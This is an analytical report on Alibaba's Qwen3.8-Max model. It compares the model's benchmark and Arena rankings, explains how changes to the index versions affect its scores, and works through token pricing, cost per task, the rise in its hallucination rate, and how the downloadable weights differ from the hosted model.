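In the chip exercise, the model had to design a small cryptographic circuit using as few logic gates as possible. It started with a description of the circuit, an empty outline and a program to check the result. Its first working design had 8,298 gates, and after about 500 interactions it had cut that to 678. Random tests checked the circuit's answers, and layout software estimated that the finished design would take up 81% less area.

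One change accounted for more than 80% of the gates removed. It replaced the first design's large divider, which computed its answer all at once, with a smaller unit that repeatedly shifts and subtracts, cutting the count to 2,010. Shift-and-subtract division is a standard technique, so the high starting count partly reflects a wasteful first design. The later reduction from 2,010 to 678 is better evidence of persistence because it took hundreds of smaller steps.

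An experienced engineer's design for the same circuit would have been a more useful baseline. Alibaba said 678 gates was the best result among the models it tested, but the release post does not name the other models or give their results. It also omits the number of clock cycles per calculation, which matters because a divider that works in steps saves space by taking more cycles. Nobody manufactured the chip, so the result shows only that the design works in software.

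The Qwen team compared Qwen3.8-Max with a named competitor in E-Commerce Bench, a shop simulation it built from anonymised data from Alibaba's shopping sites. Qwen3.8-Max turned 100,000 yuan into 416,252 over a simulated year, 38% more than the runner-up, GLM 5.2. The team's percentages imply that Qwen3.7-Max finished with about 165,000. This supports the claim of progress, but the team's account gives no results for Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 4.8, the models needed to judge the claim to second place.

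## What independent tests found

Outside evaluators could test the finished Qwen3.8-Max from 3 August 2026. The fullest results come from Artificial Analysis, which runs a fixed set of tests on every major model, and from the votes on Arena. The published scores are for the model Alibaba hosts. Artificial Analysis also has a page for the downloadable version, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, but gives it no overall score.

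### What the Intelligence Index combines

Artificial Analysis averages a model's results on several tests into one number, the Intelligence Index. In August the index had nine tests in four categories. Agentic work counted for 34% of the total, coding and scientific reasoning for 24% each, and a general category for 18%. Three of the nine tests also appear in Alibaba's table: Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. In June, Artificial Analysis had removed IFBench, the test in Alibaba's table on which Qwen3.8-Max had its largest lead over Claude Fable 5.

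The firm gives every model the same prompts and, within a test, the same harness. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, each model attempts all 89 tasks three times in the Terminus 2 harness, with at most 250 rounds of planning and action per attempt. Alibaba's table, by contrast, mixes harnesses. With a shared harness, any model may score a few points lower than it would in one that suits it better.

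The index is almost entirely English text, and Artificial Analysis tests visual reasoning separately. The index therefore doesn't cover most of what is in Alibaba's 55-row table on images and video, where Qwen3.8-Max did best by Alibaba's own figures.

### Why one report has 56 and another 58

The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* gives Qwen3.8-Max a score of 56 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point behind Kimi K3. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, which appeared after 14 August, gives it 58, two points behind K3. Alibaba announced no new version of the model in between, but Artificial Analysis moved the index from version 4.1 to 4.1.1 on 6 August, the day after it posted its evaluation of Qwen3.8-Max.

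For the new version, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that grade three of the tests. It also adopted a corrected edition of τ³-Banking, whose original grader made mistakes when an agent recovered from an earlier failure. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, and the largest rise was 2.7 points, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2.

| Model | Version 4.1 | Version 4.1.1 |
|---|---|---|
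| Claude Opus 5 | – | 63 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | 60 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 56 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 56 | 57 |
| GLM-5.2 | 51 | 53 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 46 | 47 |

All five models with two scores went up, as expected after a change of version. Rounding could explain why K3's published score rose three points when the change added at most 2.7. A model that went from 57.4 to 59.5, for example, would gain 2.1 points but appear to gain three. Even allowing for rounding, Qwen3.8-Max must have gained more than a point, more than most models did. The corrected τ³-Banking grader is a plausible reason, since Qwen does very well on that test and works through many steps, which gives it more chances to recover from a mistake.

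K3 leads Qwen in both versions, but comparing Qwen's 58 from one article with K3's 57 from the other would wrongly put Qwen ahead.

Qwen3.8-Max ranked fifth on version 4.1.1 of the index. Opus 5 and K3 held two of the four places above it, and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol almost certainly held the other two. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, reports that K3 entered the index in July in third place, behind Fable 5 and Sol. That would put their scores on version 4.1.1 between 58 and 63. Fable 5 was probably near the top of that range, because Artificial Analysis introduced Opus 5 on 24 July as having "Fable 5 level intelligence".

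Fifth place did not last long. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which came out on 14 August, scored 60 and pushed Qwen3.8-Max down to sixth.

Qwen3.8-Max compares less well on the index than in Alibaba's own table. In the table, it leads Opus 4.8 in 20 rows and trails in 10, but on the index the two are level or a point apart. Similarly, Moonshot's K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, but ranked below it on the index. Both companies chose which tests to report, so the difference is not surprising.

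### Better at office work

On some of the nine tests, Qwen3.8-Max did much better than its overall score suggests. One is GDPval-AA, in which models produce finished files for realistic assignments from a wide range of occupations. A panel of three AI models compares the work of two competitors at a time, and Artificial Analysis converts the results into Elo ratings, with the work of human experts set at 1,000.

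Qwen3.8-Max scored 1,739 on this test, 468 points more than Qwen3.7-Max and 54 more than Kimi K3's 1,685. The usual Elo formula turns such a gap into an expected win rate:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

E is the share of comparisons in which judges should prefer the higher-rated model's work, counting a tie as half a win, and d is the gap between the ratings. For Qwen's 54-point lead over K3, d/400 is 0.135 and 10^(−0.135) is about 0.733, so E is 1/1.733, or 58%. For its 468-point lead over Qwen3.7-Max, E is 94%.

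The same formula gives Qwen3.8-Max a win rate of almost 99% against the human experts. That figure reflects the preferences of AI judges, which may favor thoroughness and tidy presentation more than an employer would, and it doesn't show that the model can replace the experts.

Reports differ on whether Qwen came second or third on GDPval-AA. The Decoder puts only Claude Opus 5 ahead of it. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* also puts Fable 5 ahead, by four points, at 1,743. The ratings move slightly as new comparisons come in, and Opus 5's fell from 1,852 to 1,846 between the two articles. A four-point lead gives Fable 5 an expected win rate of 50.6% against Qwen, so the two were practically tied.

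GDPval-AA probably accounts for a large part of Qwen's improvement on the index. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the Elo rating and divides by 2,000, so a gain of 468 Elo points becomes 23 points on a scale of 100. If the two agentic tests split their 34% weight equally, GDPval-AA added about four of the ten points that Qwen3.8-Max gained over its predecessor. The model also took far more steps per task, which made each task more expensive.

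The other agentic test was τ³-Banking, in which a model handles requests from simulated bank customers. Qwen3.8-Max completed 51.3% of the tasks, the best result of any model Artificial Analysis had tested. It still failed almost half of them, so a bank could not let it serve customers unsupervised.

### More likely to guess

AA-Omniscience is a set of factual questions that the model has to answer from memory, without searching the web, though it may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis reports the model's accuracy, which is the share of all questions it gets right, and its hallucination rate, which is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining.

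Accuracy stayed at around 31% from Qwen3.7-Max to Qwen3.8-Max, but the hallucination rate rose from 23% to 40%.

| Result | Qwen3.7-Max | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 310 | 310 |
| Wrong answers | 159 | 276 |
| No answer | 531 | 414 |

Qwen3.8-Max answers about 117 more questions than Qwen3.7-Max but gets no more right, so the older model's caution had lost it almost no correct answers. The main effect for users is that the new model's answers are less reliable. About 66% of the answers Qwen3.7-Max gave were right, compared with 53% for Qwen3.8-Max.

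Artificial Analysis also combines the two figures into an Omniscience score by subtracting wrong answers from right ones. In the example, this score falls by about 12 points. The Decoder reports a fall of 10, and a rise in accuracy of a point or less would explain the difference.

Qwen3.8-Max probably became less reliable about facts, even as it improved so much at office work, because of how it was trained, though Alibaba has not explained the change. The two tests reward different behaviour. An agent that is unsure whether a command will work can try it, read the error message and try again. A wrong guess wastes one step, while giving up usually means failing the task. Alibaba trained Qwen3.8-Max with reinforcement learning on a great many tasks of this kind, which can teach a model to always produce something. When the model answers a question from memory, it gets no error message to prompt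 it to correct a wrong guess.

The steady accuracy fits this explanation, because training on tool use adds few new facts to a model but can change its confidence threshold for answering.

Avoiding hallucinations counted for only 4% of the total in version 4.1 of the index, so a rise of 17 percentage points in Qwen3.8-Max's hallucination rate lowered its score by only about 0.7 points. The separate results are more useful than the total to a buyer who wants a model to answer factual questions directly. The higher rate matters less when the model can look things up and does so.

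Qwen3.8-Max also scored two points lower than its predecessor on AA-LCR, which tests whether a model can combine information from very long texts. This is much weaker evidence of a decline. In September, Artificial Analysis corrected errors and ambiguities in the test's answer keys, and a few faulty questions could produce a difference of that size.

### Arena's voters

Arena turns its visitors' votes into Elo ratings, with separate lists for different kinds of work. Voters don't know which models they are comparing, so they can't favor a famous name. But they may not notice a factual error in a well-written answer, and most won't spend hours checking a large program.

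On launch day, Alibaba reported that Qwen3.8-Max ranked fifth in text, second in vision and fourth in front-end code. Its vision rating was 1,301, behind only Fable 5's 1,315. The 14-point gap means Fable 5 should win about 52% of direct comparisons between the two. It would take about 2,400 such votes to reduce the margin of error to two percentage points, so the order of two models this close could easily be due to chance.

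The front-end ratings were just as close. Qwen3.8-Max had 1,667, Kimi K3 1,675 and Claude Opus 5 1,686, so the formula gives win rates against Qwen of 51% for K3 and 53% for Opus 5.

| Test | Higher-rated model | Lower-rated model | Gap | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, vision | Claude Fable 5 | Qwen3.8-Max | 14 | 52% |
| Arena, front-end code | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-Max | 8 | 51% |
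| Arena, front-end code | Claude Opus 5 | Qwen3.8-Max | 19 | 53% |
| GDPval-AA | Qwen3.8-Max | Kimi K3 | 54 | 58% |
| GDPval-AA | Claude Opus 5 | Qwen3.8-Max | 107 | 65% |

A week later, Qwen3.8-Max had fallen to sixth in text, with a rating of 1,497, according to Internet Info Agency's *Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Other Chinese AI Models Shine in Arena Rankings* (2026). Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, which was new that week, ranked fourth and had probably pushed Qwen down a place.

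In the same rankings, Qwen3.8-Max is eighth on Arena's general code list, two places behind K3. Alibaba's launch statement gave only the front-end rank. Front-end work may suit Qwen better, since the model was trained to look at the pages it builds and correct them. It is also the kind of programming that voters can judge at a glance.

### A test of the July preview

Nearly all the outside results are for the finished model, but Trilogy AI's *Qwen 3.8 Max Benchmark* compared the July preview with Kimi K3. Each model received copies of two unfamiliar software projects for making videos and had to decide how to divide the work between the projects, from planning and storyboards to final assembly. It then had to write a report covering a migration plan, tests and risks, with an exact code reference for every important claim.

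K3 and the preview recommended the same design. K3 scored 83 out of 100 in a blind review, and the preview's score differed by three points. This suggests the preview was already a serious competitor to K3 at this kind of work, but a single assignment can't show which model was better in general.

### Epoch AI, METR and CAISI

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It infers each benchmark's difficulty from the results of all the models that have taken it, and scores a model only if it has at least four results. Epoch fixes GPT-5's score at 150.

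In Epoch AI's table from the summer of 2026, Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2, Opus 4.8 scored 158.3 and Fable 5 scored 161.0. Qwen3.8-Max therefore needed to score about eight points higher than its predecessor to match Fable 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, slightly above Fable 5, but the uncertainty around each score is several points wide, so it was unclear whether Fable 5 was the top model on Epoch's measure.

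Epoch AI also warns that developers of open-weight models may tune them to well-known benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. If so, public tests make these models look closer to the best closed ones than they are. That is a reason to give more weight to private tests, whose questions the developers can't see.

METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of tasks an AI agent can handle, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In mid-August, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed no update for Qwen3.8-Max or Kimi K3, and its latest update was from May. METR doesn't promise to cover every important model, and an evaluation takes at least a week or two.

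METR's method is still useful for interpreting Alibaba's account of the 16 days Qwen3.8-Max spent on oh-my-cli. A time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a skilled person, not by how long the agent runs. An agent could work for 16 days on something a skilled programmer would finish in three days or thirty, and Alibaba has not published an estimate of the human time.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has evaluated several Chinese models. In early December 2026, its parent agency, NIST, listed assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, but none of Qwen3.8-Max.

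CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, before the company released the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only the model's skill at cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks.

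K3 was only three points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index in August despite its weakness in cybersecurity, so a model can score near the top overall and still be far behind in one field. Without a comparable test, it is unknown whether Qwen3.8-Max has a similar weakness.

### From September to December

TechNode reported that, according to Alibaba, the September snapshot, Qwen3.8-Max-0902, scored 1,691 on Arena's front-end ranking, up 22 points and enough for first place. By the Elo formula, voters should prefer the snapshot to the August version about 53% of the time. This small improvement could lift the model from fourth place to first because the top ratings were so close together.

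Artificial Analysis, meanwhile, made its index much harder. Version 4.2, released on 4 September, dropped GPQA Diamond because the best models had nearly reached its maximum score (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The new version added long office projects and questions about long PDF documents, and doubled the weight of private test material to 40%. Later that month, Artificial Analysis replaced τ³-Banking with another test and Terminal-Bench 2.1 with a newer edition. Version 5, released in October, dropped GDPval-AA and added new tests of coding and scientific work.

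These changes lowered every model's score. Kimi K3 fell from 60 in August to 44 on version 4.3.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs Kimi K3*. The small Qwen3.8-27B fell from 52 to 34. Willison (2026) had called its score of 52 astonishing for its size in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

| Index version | Period in 2026 | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Max |
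|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | June to August | 57 | – | 56 |
| 4.1.1 | August to September | 60 | 52 | 58 |
| 4.3.2 | September to October | 44 | 34 | – |
| 5.0.2 | Late 2026 | – | – | 34 (0902 snapshot) |

Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* gives the September snapshot a score of 34 on version 5.0.2. August's score of 58 is on a different scale, so the 24-point difference does not measure a decline in the model. The score of 34 also does not show that the snapshot is equal to Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 34 on an easier version.

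However, the model's position relative to others got worse. In August it ranked fifth among all models. On version 5.0.2, the snapshot scores ten points below the median of 44 for models in its price class.

One reason is that competitors released better models. By early September, Claude Fable 5.1 led the index, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis listed the leading companies in order as Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Z.ai and Google, which left Alibaba no higher than eighth. A month earlier, Qwen3.8-Max had scored one point higher than Meta's best model.

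The choice of tests also worked against Qwen. Its two best results in August were on GDPval-AA and τ³-Banking, and version 5 includes neither. Avoiding hallucinations, where the August model was weak, now counts for 5% instead of 4%. Heavier use of private tests may have hurt it too, if Alibaba had tuned the model to public ones, but the published scores aren't enough to separate these effects.

Qwen4-Max, which replaced Qwen3.8-Max in November, scores 43 on version 5, nine points more than the snapshot but only about the median for the snapshot's price class. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's low-priced Muse Ember both scored 36 in November, two points above the snapshot. Raschka lists Mistral Large 4, a European open-weight model from October, at 26.

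### Which model was second in July?

The August results allow a rough test of Alibaba's claim if the comparison is limited to models released by 19 July, which excludes Claude Opus 5.

| List | Rank in August | Rank without Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| τ³-Banking | 1 | 1 |
| Arena, vision | 2 | 2 |
| GDPval-AA | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 |
| Arena, front-end code | 4 | 3 |
| Intelligence Index | 5 | 4 |
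| Arena, text | 5, then 6 | 4 or 5 at best |
| Arena, general code | 8 | 7 at best |

Qwen3.8-Max ranked near the top in all of these tests, and "second only to Fable 5" is a fair description of its results on GDPval-AA, where the two models were practically tied, and on Arena's vision list. On the Intelligence Index, the broadest of these measures, it would have ranked fourth among the models available when Alibaba made its claim, behind Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The preview on sale that day may have been weaker than the version tested, since Alibaba kept improving the model for another two weeks before the evaluators tested it.

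## Price per token and cost per finished task

When Alibaba replaced Qwen3.7-Max with Qwen3.8-Max, it cut its international token prices by at least a fifth. But the new model used so many more tokens that the average task in Artificial Analysis' tests cost about twice as much as before.

### The list prices

| Price per million tokens | Qwen3.7-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $2.50 | $2.00 | −20% |
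| Output | $7.50 | $6.00 | −20% |
| Cached input | $0.50 | $0.25 | −50% |

Cached input is text the model has already processed in an earlier request. An agent sends a lot of it, because each request starts with the same instructions and tool definitions and then repeats the conversation so far. If the start of a new request exactly matches a stored one, the provider can reuse the earlier computation and charge less for that text. *Silent and Costly* (2026) puts the usual cached price at roughly a tenth of the normal input price. Alibaba charges an eighth for Qwen3.8-Max.

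Reports differ on the older model's cached price because Alibaba has two kinds of caching. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* lists $0.25, which would mean the price was not cut. That is apparently the rate for explicit caching, where the developer marks the text to store. The Decoder gives $0.50, which matches Alibaba's usual rate for automatic caching, so it is the right figure to compare with the new $0.25.

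In China, Qwen3.8-Max costs 12 yuan per million input tokens, 36 for output and 1.5 for cached input. Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing* lists the same input and output prices for Qwen3.7-Max, so customers in China apparently got no cut in either. The reduction applied to Alibaba's international and US services, where Qwen3.7-Max tokens cost 56% more than in China and Qwen3.8-Max tokens cost 25% more.

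祝 reported that Qwen3.8-Max's international prices were 40% of Claude Opus 5's for input and 24% for output, which puts Opus 5 at $5 and $25. Qwen3.8-Max costs 20% as much as Claude Fable 5 for input and 12% for output. These percentages apply to the cost of a finished task only if both models use the same number of tokens.

Alibaba also advertised lower computing costs and latency than a dense model of similar size, which would use all its parameters for every token. This is a reasonable claim about the computation per token, but customers pay for all the tokens in a task.

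### Twice the cost per task

Artificial Analysis calculates an average cost per task for its Intelligence Index, weighting each test as the index does. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports $1.13 for Qwen3.8-Max and $0.54 for Qwen3.7-Max. The Decoder's figures, from a few days earlier, differ by a cent.

| Model | Cost per index task, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.03 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | $1.13 |
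| Kimi K3 | $0.86 |
| GLM-5.2 | $0.57 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | $0.54 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | $0.40 |

Qwen3.8-Max still cost 44% less per task than Opus 4.8, which scored about the same. But Kimi K3 scored higher for about a quarter less, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 came within a point of Qwen's score for about a third of the cost.

Because prices fell, the rise in cost understates the rise in token use. At the old prices, the same work would have cost between $1.41 (if all the tokens were fresh input and output) and $2.26 (if all were cached input). The new model's token use, valued at constant prices, was therefore 2.6 to 4.2 times its predecessor's.

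Researchers had already seen low token prices lead to high bills. According to *The Price of Thinking* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that the listed prices of reasoning models can differ from what customers pay.

### Why extra steps cost so much

The increase was largest on GDPval-AA, the office-work test where Qwen3.8-Max gained 468 Elo points. The model took about 4.6 times as many steps per task as Qwen3.7-Max (64 versus 14), but its input tokens grew 15-fold because, according to The Decoder, the test sends the full conversation history back to the model at every step.

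Suppose each step adds d tokens to the history. The model reads d tokens at the first step, 2d at the second and 3d at the third, so over n steps it reads:

d + 2d + 3d + … + nd = d · n(n + 1) / 2

For 14 steps the total is 105d, and for 64 steps it is 2,080d, or about 20 times as much. The reported increase is only 15-fold, perhaps because every request also includes the task's opening instructions. These add the same amount at each step, so their total grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Instructions about three and a half times as long as an average step would lower the predicted ratio to 15, and shorter steps in the new model would also lower it.

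The formula works well on another model. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks at different effort settings, which control how much a model reasons and acts before it finishes. On tasks that the model solved at every setting, the average number of calls rose from 14.7 at the lowest effort to 28.4 at the highest. Input charges rose from $0.17 to $0.60 per task, a factor of 3.5, and the formula predicts 3.6.

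With d set at 2,000 tokens and Qwen3.8-Max's prices, the input costs are as follows.

| | 14 steps | 64 steps |
|---|---|---|
| New tokens | 28,000 | 128,000 |
| Repeated tokens | 182,000 | 4,032,000 |
| Total input | 210,000 | 4,160,000 |
| Cost without caching | $0.42 | $8.32 |
| Cost with all repeated tokens cached | $0.10 | $1.26 |

Caching cuts the cost of the long run by 85%, but that run still costs more than 12 times as much as the short one. Repeated text makes up about four-fifths of the long run's cost, even at an eighth of the normal price. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in real coding runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, where cached input was the largest cost in every phase.

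At Qwen3.7-Max's prices, the 14-step run would have cost $0.16. Alibaba's price cuts would have offset an increase from 14 steps to about 19, but the new model took 64. The average cost per index task only doubled because GDPval-AA was one of nine tests, and some of the others need only a single answer.

### What the calculation leaves out

The example leaves out output tokens, which cost three times as much as fresh input. If the model wrote 500 tokens at each step, the long run would cost another $0.19 and the short one $0.04. On long tasks, the tokens the model reads probably add more to the cost than the tokens it generates, although *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* attributes the model's high cost to the number it generates.

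This estimate also excludes the first prompt. Instructions and tool definitions totaling 10,000 tokens would appear in all 64 requests, adding 640,000 input tokens, or about $0.18 with caching.

The larger risk is a cache miss, when the provider can't reuse its earlier processing and charges the full price. At step 64 the model rereads 126,000 earlier tokens, so one miss there would add $0.22, twice the cost of the whole 14-step run. Alibaba Cloud's *Context Cache* says that automatic caching does not guarantee a hit.

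Developers can use explicit caching for more certainty. According to CometAPI, storing text costs $2.50 per million tokens and reading it back costs $0.17. At those rates, the 64-step run would cost about $1.01 instead of $1.26, while the 14-step run would still cost $0.10. But explicit entries expire after five minutes without use, so an agent that waits longer for a program to finish would have to pay to store its history again.

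The actual saving from caching depends on the provider and the task. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) found that caching cut costs by 41% to 80% across 500 agent sessions with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis now accounts for this by combining each model's token counts with live measurements of how often its cache works.

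### Better work or wasted steps?

The extra steps may be the reason the new model's work was better. In an office task, an agent can use them to open another source file, recalculate a spreadsheet or check the layout of a finished document. GDPval-AA gives no credit for steps that don't improve the finished files, and Qwen3.8-Max's results on it improved a lot. An extra 59 cents per task is cheap for a company that would otherwise pay an employee to correct the work, but it adds $590,000 to the monthly bill of a company that runs a million routine tasks a month.

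But studies of other models give reasons to suspect waste. Bai and colleagues had eight models each attempt 500 software problems four times. When they ranked a model's four runs on the same problem by cost, accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the most expensive runs, agents were more likely to view and edit the same files repeatedly. Models that used many tokens did so even on the problems that all eight solved, which suggests that token use depends on the model as well as the difficulty of the task. About half of the file actions by the more expensive models, which included Alibaba's older Qwen3-Coder, were repeats.

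Sun and colleagues found that agents checked their own work more at high effort, whether they passed or failed the task. Agents often solved more tasks at higher effort, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 command-line tasks at its second-highest setting and 73 at its highest. Sun and colleagues ran each task only once per setting, so chance could explain a difference that small.

Neither study included Qwen3.8-Max, and its gain on GDPval-AA is too large for all the extra steps to have been pointless repetition. Most likely, many of them helped and some did not. Alibaba's description of the model's reward system mentions no penalty for taking more steps, which is consistent with this explanation.

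Customers can partly control the cost by choosing among Qwen3.8-Max's four reasoning settings (none, low, medium and xhigh), the highest of which is the default. Running the GDPval-AA tasks at a lower setting would show how much of the improvement depends on the extra work. Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest setting and raising it only when a check shows that the task has failed. But turning reasoning off completely can raise the cost. On tasks it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6 Luna cost 4.6 times as much with no reasoning as at low effort, because it averaged 21.5 calls instead of 5.4.

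High token use also raises the cost of shorter jobs. The software company TrueFoundry tested three models on ten small coding tasks in three rounds. Qwen3.8-Max solved every task, for $0.0144 to $0.0284 each depending on the round. GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $0.007 per solved task. Ten tasks are too few to rank the models, but the twofold difference between Qwen's rounds shows how hard its costs are to predict.

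### What changed with Qwen4-Max

Alibaba presented lower cost as one of the main improvements in Qwen4-Max. On the Korean PyTorch forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (박, 2026) summarised Alibaba's results on Work360, the company's own test of office tasks. Qwen4-Max used 24% to 35% fewer tokens per task than Qwen3.8-Max, and the average cost fell 62%, from $4.43 to $1.67.

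Using fewer tokens alone would have cut the cost to between $2.88 and $3.37. Lower prices account for the rest, which is more than half of the overall reduction in proportional terms. Alibaba cut the input price by another 25% and the cached-input price by 70%, which helps most with long tasks, where most of the input is repeated.

TechNode reported the result in yuan, as a 58% fall from 26.58 to 11.16 per task. The reduction is probably smaller because Alibaba cut its input and output prices in China by only a sixth.

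Qwen4-Max scores higher than Qwen3.8-Max on outside tests and uses fewer tokens on Alibaba's, so at least some of the older model's work was avoidable. But Qwen3.8-Max may have needed that work to reach an acceptable result, since a weaker model makes more mistakes and needs more steps to correct them. The drop in steps may also be smaller than the drop in tokens suggests. By the formula for resent history, taking 13% to 19% fewer steps of the same length would reduce token use by 24% to 35%. The token counts also come from a test that Alibaba built and ran itself.

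### Speed and the September snapshot

Qwen3.8-Max was also slower than its predecessor. In DeepLearning.AI's articles, Qwen3.7-Max produced 208.3 tokens per second and Qwen3.8-Max produced 77.6. At those speeds, a 10,000-token answer would take Qwen3.7-Max 48 seconds and Qwen3.8-Max 129 seconds. A later measurement in Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max vs. GPT-5.1 (high)* was 46 tokens per second. Speed also depends on the provider's hardware and how busy it is, so the model itself may not be the cause of the decline.

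Artificial Analysis measured the September snapshot, Qwen3.8-Max-0902, at 66 tokens per second. On version 5.0.2 of the index, the snapshot took 43.3 minutes per task, while the median for comparable models was 11.7. The firm calculates this time by dividing a model's output by its speed, so the snapshot's time and speed imply about 170,000 output tokens per task.

The snapshot cost $10.03 per task, almost nine times the August figure, at the same list prices. The two averages come from different tests, so they don't show that the snapshot uses nine times as many tokens as the August model. One of the new tests, AA-Briefcase, consists of office tasks with thousands of source files and allows up to 500 steps. If each step added 2,000 tokens, a 500-step run would read about 250 million tokens and cost about $64 for input alone, even if every repeated token were read from the cache.

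At list price, 170,000 output tokens cost about $1, so input made up roughly nine-tenths of the snapshot's cost per task. Over the whole index, the snapshot read 14.6 billion tokens and wrote 151 million, a ratio of about 97 to 1. The bill for long agentic work is therefore likely to depend more on the cached input price and the number of steps than on the output price.

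## What the downloadable weights contain and what the licence allows

Users can run Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B on their own hardware or buy access from another host instead of paying Alibaba per token. Qwen's model card describes several differences between this model and the hosted Qwen3.8-Max.

| Feature | Hosted Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Text, images, video | Text only |
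| Reasoning before each answer | Optional | Always on |
| Context window | About 1 million tokens by default | 262,144 tokens, extensible to 1,010,000 |
| Alibaba's built-in tools | Included | Not included |

The missing image input also affects coding. The downloadable model can write a web page but, unlike the hosted model, it can't view the page and correct it, so it has to rely on error messages and automatic tests.

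Compulsory reasoning raises the cost of simple jobs. A company that wants to sort a million emails into folders needs only one word per email, but the downloaded model will reason before each answer. Users can set the reasoning effort to low but can't turn it off. Unsloth, a company that compresses open models for smaller machines, points out in *Qwen3.8 - How to Run Locally* that the model also keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation by default, which uses more tokens.

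*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* lists the million-token context window among the features missing from the download. The window is off by default, but vLLM gives a command that turns it on. It is less clear how well the model works at that length, because the longest retrieval test in Qwen's model card stops at 256,000 tokens. In *Qwen3.8-2.4T*, a Hacker News thread started by Philpax, one user reported extending the older Qwen3.5 to 600,000 tokens and finding it stable up to about 480,000. The two models share a design, but this is one person's experience.

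Other commenters in the thread were disappointed. One saw no advantage over Kimi K3, given the "intentional capability loss", and another expected someone to attach the image component of an older Kimi model.

### Which scores describe the download

Alibaba published its 31 text scores under the name of the hosted product, Qwen3.8-Max. The download is text-only, so Alibaba's image and video scores and the model's second place on Arena's vision list can't apply to it. The cloud company Vercel attributes scores of 86.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 93.0 on PaperBench to the download, but Qwen published both for Qwen3.8-Max.

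The chip company NVIDIA ran the downloadable weights and published its results in *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-NVFP4* (2026), the model card for its four-bit version of the model.

| Benchmark | Alibaba's score for Qwen3.8-Max | NVIDIA, download at 16 bits | NVIDIA, download at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 92.6 | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| IFBench | 82.8 | 79.9 | 81.7 |
| HLE, without tools | 43.6 | 41.4 | 40.6 |
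| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 86.6 | 76.0 | 76.4 |

The science score matches and two others are close, so on questions with short answers the download performs about as well as Alibaba's table indicates. On Terminal-Bench, however, it scores 10.6 points lower, a difference of about nine of the test's 89 tasks. That gap would turn Qwen's two-point lead over Claude Fable 5 into a clear deficit.

Differences in the test set-up probably explain much of the gap. Alibaba ran its model in Claude Code with a five-hour limit, while NVIDIA names neither its harness nor its time limit. But changing the harness shifted the scores of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 by only three to five points on this test. A shortage of output tokens is also unlikely to be the cause, since NVIDIA allowed twice as many as Alibaba. Either NVIDIA's conditions were much harsher or the hosted model is better at this kind of work than the downloadable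 one. Running both versions in the same harness would show which explanation is right.

### Why the whole model has to stay in memory

The downloadable model uses 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion parameters for each token, so it needs about one twenty-fifth of the arithmetic of a dense model the same size. All the parameters must still be stored, because the next token may need different experts, which aren't known until the routers select them.

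On a busy server, nearly all of the experts are in use at any moment. Each token goes to 10 of the 512 routed experts in a layer. If the choices were random and independent, the share of experts needed to process n tokens at once would be:

1 − (1 − 10/512)ⁿ

Generating one token uses 2% of the experts. If the choice of experts were random, generating one token each for 32 users at once would use 47% of them, and for 128 users 92%. Real choices aren't random, so the true shares for these batches will be somewhat lower, but a host still can't leave most of the model on a slow disk and fetch experts as needed.

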